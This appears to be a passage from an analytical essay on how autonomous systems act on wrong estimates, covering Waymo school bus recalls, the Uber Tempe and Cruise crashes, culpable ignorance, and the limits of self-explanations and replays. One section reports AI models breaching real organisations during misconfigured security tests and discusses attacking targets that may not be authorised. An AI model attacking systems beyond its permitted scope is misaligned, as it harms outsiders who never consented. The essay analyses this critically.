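If passing a bus with active signals seriously injures a child once in 1,000 times, and waiting injures someone once in 100,000 times, the break-even probability that the signals are active is 1%. The taxi should therefore keep waiting or ask again. A system that replaces its own estimate with a person's answer assumes that the person is never wrong. One "no" would be enough only if remote workers missed active signals no more than about once in 900 buses.

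Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars were passing school buses, but for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly treated some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and moved them on to let the bus through, which would have been considerate if the bus had been trying to leave.

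Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. With the new software, cars no longer put getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying stopped while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. This fix protects children only if the car registers the signals, and in January the remote worker told the car that there were none.

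On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car receives one only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it. The number of stopped buses the cars encountered and the share they passed would be better evidence.

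Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls. One followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Software has to be designed to assume, as a person would, that an officer who is briefly out of sight is still there.

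### AI models in misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were misconfigured, and the incidents dated back to April.

Testers normally allow a model to attack only practice systems, or systems whose owners have agreed. Whether an attack was appropriate given what the model believed therefore depends on what it took its target to be. A model that treated a real company's system as part of the exercise, with no sign otherwise, resembles Oedipus, who had no doubt to act on. But if the model found signs of a real owner and carried on, it has no such excuse, even if its instructions told it to attack, because the permission never covered outsiders.

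A model may also be unsure whether a target is real or part of a test. Suppose it puts the chance that the target is real at 5%. Pausing to ask would delay the testers by a few minutes, while going ahead may harm strangers who never agreed to take part. Asking is clearly better, even at a much lower probability, but a model that acted only on the more likely description would attack.

### What counts as the machine's evidence

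For most of the approach in Tempe, keeping a steady speed was right given what the car's software had concluded, but wrong given the evidence in its sensor readings. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, six months newer than the version in the car. The company told the NTSB that the newer software correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It said the newer software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

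One might object that sensor readings are evidence only for a system that can interpret them. We don't blame a passer-by who can't read X-rays for missing a fracture that one clearly shows. On this view, the car in Tempe had no evidence of a pedestrian, only numbers from which better software could have inferred one. The objection has some force, because if readings counted as evidence even for systems that couldn't interpret them, any future improvement in software would turn today's reasonable decisions into wrong ones.

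A system can fairly be judged against what a competent interpreter could have concluded with the methods available at the time. The car in Tempe fails this test because keeping an object's past positions when its class changes requires no scientific advance, and those positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. In San Francisco, a camera on the left side of the taxi had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout the event. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, while remote workers who watched the video understood that the taxi had hit someone. In Austin, the signals were flashing red lights and stop arms, which are designed to be easy to see.

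### Culpable ignorance

Blaming a car for overlooking something would achieve nothing, but people decided what its software would register, remember and ignore. *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, examines how an earlier failure can make someone blameworthy for not knowing something. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know that this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls his failure to read them a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant of the danger, and the treatment that follows an "unwitting wrongful act".

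The two acts are usually further apart for machines, and different people may be involved. Long before the car encountered the woman in Tempe, Uber's engineers had designed its software to discard an object's history. Nobody at Uber needed to foresee her in particular to know that people might cross away from crosswalks, a hazard the software had no way to anticipate. The company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators for such crossings, which they occasionally encountered.

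Cruise has a better excuse for not foreseeing the exact sequence in San Francisco. It estimated that its software would cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Some of its staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic". But designers can prepare for this kind of ignorance without predicting the exact accident. A car's sensors will sometimes fail to detect a person it has hit, because the person may end up too close to the car. A rule that the car stays still until somebody has checked would cover many accidents that nobody has imagined.

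It can be hard to show that the earlier failure was culpable. Perhaps the engineers who chose to discard tracking histories did not realise what could happen. We then have to ask whether they should have realised, and whether their ignorance came from a still earlier failure, such as skipping a test. We can trace failures back a long way without finding anyone who knowingly took a bad risk, but we can often find a point after which someone had clear warning.

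The warnings about the school bus incidents are unusually well documented. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. Before the company filed its recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to it about a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin. She asked whether the cars had stopped operating while pupils were travelling. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district eventually counted 23 incidents and said they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

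Waymo could reasonably have trusted its update at first, since it had tested it before release. That trust became harder to justify with each new incident. Waymo refused the Austin district's request to suspend service during school bus hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Waymo could have stopped all of its cars for a few hours a day, although it could point out that they had hit nobody and that human drivers pass school buses too. The five human drivers who apparently did so on 12 January made separate mistakes, which no single decision of that kind could have prevented.

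Smith also asks whether a culpably ignorant person is to blame for the harm that follows, or only for the failure that left them ignorant. Suppose two doctors neglect to read the same journal, but only one ever treats a premature baby. If they are to blame only for the neglect, they are equally to blame. By the same reasoning, a company whose car passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone may deserve as much blame as one whose equally careless design leads to a child's injury. People disagree about this, and courts usually treat the cases differently because only one has a victim. Regulators have good reason to act on a careless design whether or not it has injured anyone.

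### Who answers for the estimate

In Tempe, the operator was the last person who could have prevented the collision, and she had agreed to watch the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her failure was serious, but she had no control over how the software tracked objects or whether it would warn her in time. People are also known to do this job badly, because their attention drifts when they almost never have to intervene. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

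The remote worker in Michigan had even less control, since the worker answered one question and did not decide how the car would use the answer. Whether the worker was careless depends on what the screen showed and how long the worker had to look at it. If the picture was blurred, or was taken at a moment when the flashing lights were dark, a careful person might have given the same answer. Waymo designed the question and the system that acted on the answer, and could have required a second opinion before a car drove past a school bus.

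Engineers are responsible for the assumptions they build in, such as that an unknown object will stay where it is. But an engineer who reports a weakness usually cannot stop the cars from operating, and may not know how other teams depend on the module. The company decides how much testing is enough, what backup to provide and when to suspend service, and it receives the reports from the road. The company is therefore normally responsible for a wrong estimate, and individuals share the blame to the extent that they had relevant knowledge and the power to act on it.

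The company responsible for an incident may have an owner that shaped its decisions. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's report on the San Francisco case quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at its owner, General Motors. Both companies were clients of the firm. An inquiry that examines only the subsidiary cannot show whether its owner pressed it to expand too quickly.

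### Why an explanation can repeat the error

Suppose the software in the Tempe car had output an explanation of its decision 2.5 seconds before the impact. It might have said that a bicycle was in the next lane and would stay there, so the car did not need to brake. This would have described the software's reasoning accurately, but it would have been useless as a warning because it contained the same mistakes as the decision.

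The problem affects any explanation that a system derives only from its own picture of the scene. Call that picture *s*, and let the action and the explanation both depend on *s* alone:

action = A(*s*), explanation = E(*s*)

If a cyclist riding along the next lane and a woman walking across it produce the same *s*, the system gives the same explanation, E, for both. However detailed E is, it can't show which of them is there. Finding the error requires information that *s* does not contain, such as the raw sensor readings, images from another camera or the outcome.

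The same limit applies to an AI model's explanation of why it attacked a system. "The target was part of the test" may accurately report what the model assumed, but it would read the same if the assumption were false. Network records and the testers' configuration can show who owned the target. The explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its decision.

Explanations are still useful for finding bad rules. An accurate account of the final second in Tempe would have included "collision predicted, braking suppressed", and anyone reading it could see what was wrong without knowing whether the object was a bicycle or a pedestrian. Readers can therefore use an explanation to check whether an action suited the system's estimate, but not whether the estimate was correct.

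### What logs and replays can reveal

A log that covers several seconds can expose some false estimates, because they may contradict one another. In Tempe, the software classified an object on the road as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a vehicle again and then as a bicycle, all within about three seconds. Real objects do not change like that, so an investigator could tell from the sequence that the software did not know what it was tracking, even without finding out what was there. Software could make the same check while driving, and slow the car when an object's class keeps changing.

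A search for broken parts would not have revealed the fault in either the Tempe or the San Francisco car. The Tempe system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure in San Francisco. Both systems were doing what their designers had programmed them to do, so investigators had to compare the software's conclusions with the underlying recordings. In Austin, the best evidence came from cameras on the school bus, which were there to catch drivers who passed it.

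A log that ends too soon can also mislead. Seconds after the collision in San Francisco, the taxi sent Cruise's remote centre a three-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. Cruise's first statement to the press, made before its employees in San Francisco knew about the dragging, focused on the Nissan. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew what had happened. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. The law firm's report, which Cruise published, found no proof of intent to deceive. Still, an account that mentioned only the Nissan and the first impact gave officials a false picture, although each statement was true. California suspended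 the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

Replays can reveal more than logs because engineers can change one part of the software and run the same sensor data through it again. If keeping the tracking history is enough to make the software predict the crossing, erasing it was a cause of the failure. Uber's replay did not isolate causes, since the September 2018 software included many changes at once. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. Passing it does not show how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road.

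Recorded data also stops matching the scene once the new software acts differently from the original. If the car had braked 4 seconds before the impact, its sensors would have been in different places from then on, and the woman might have reacted to the car slowing down. Engineers have to simulate everything after that point. And a replay cannot recover anything the sensors did not detect.

A replay of a single crash also cannot show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. A program that brakes for every shadow would pass the Tempe replay. To tell whether a change is an improvement, engineers have to run it on thousands of ordinary drives as well, including near misses and the many times an odd shape at the roadside was harmless. Companies therefore need to keep recordings of uneventful drives, not just of crashes. For cars that can ask for help, the recordings should include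 each question, the picture the remote worker saw and the answer.
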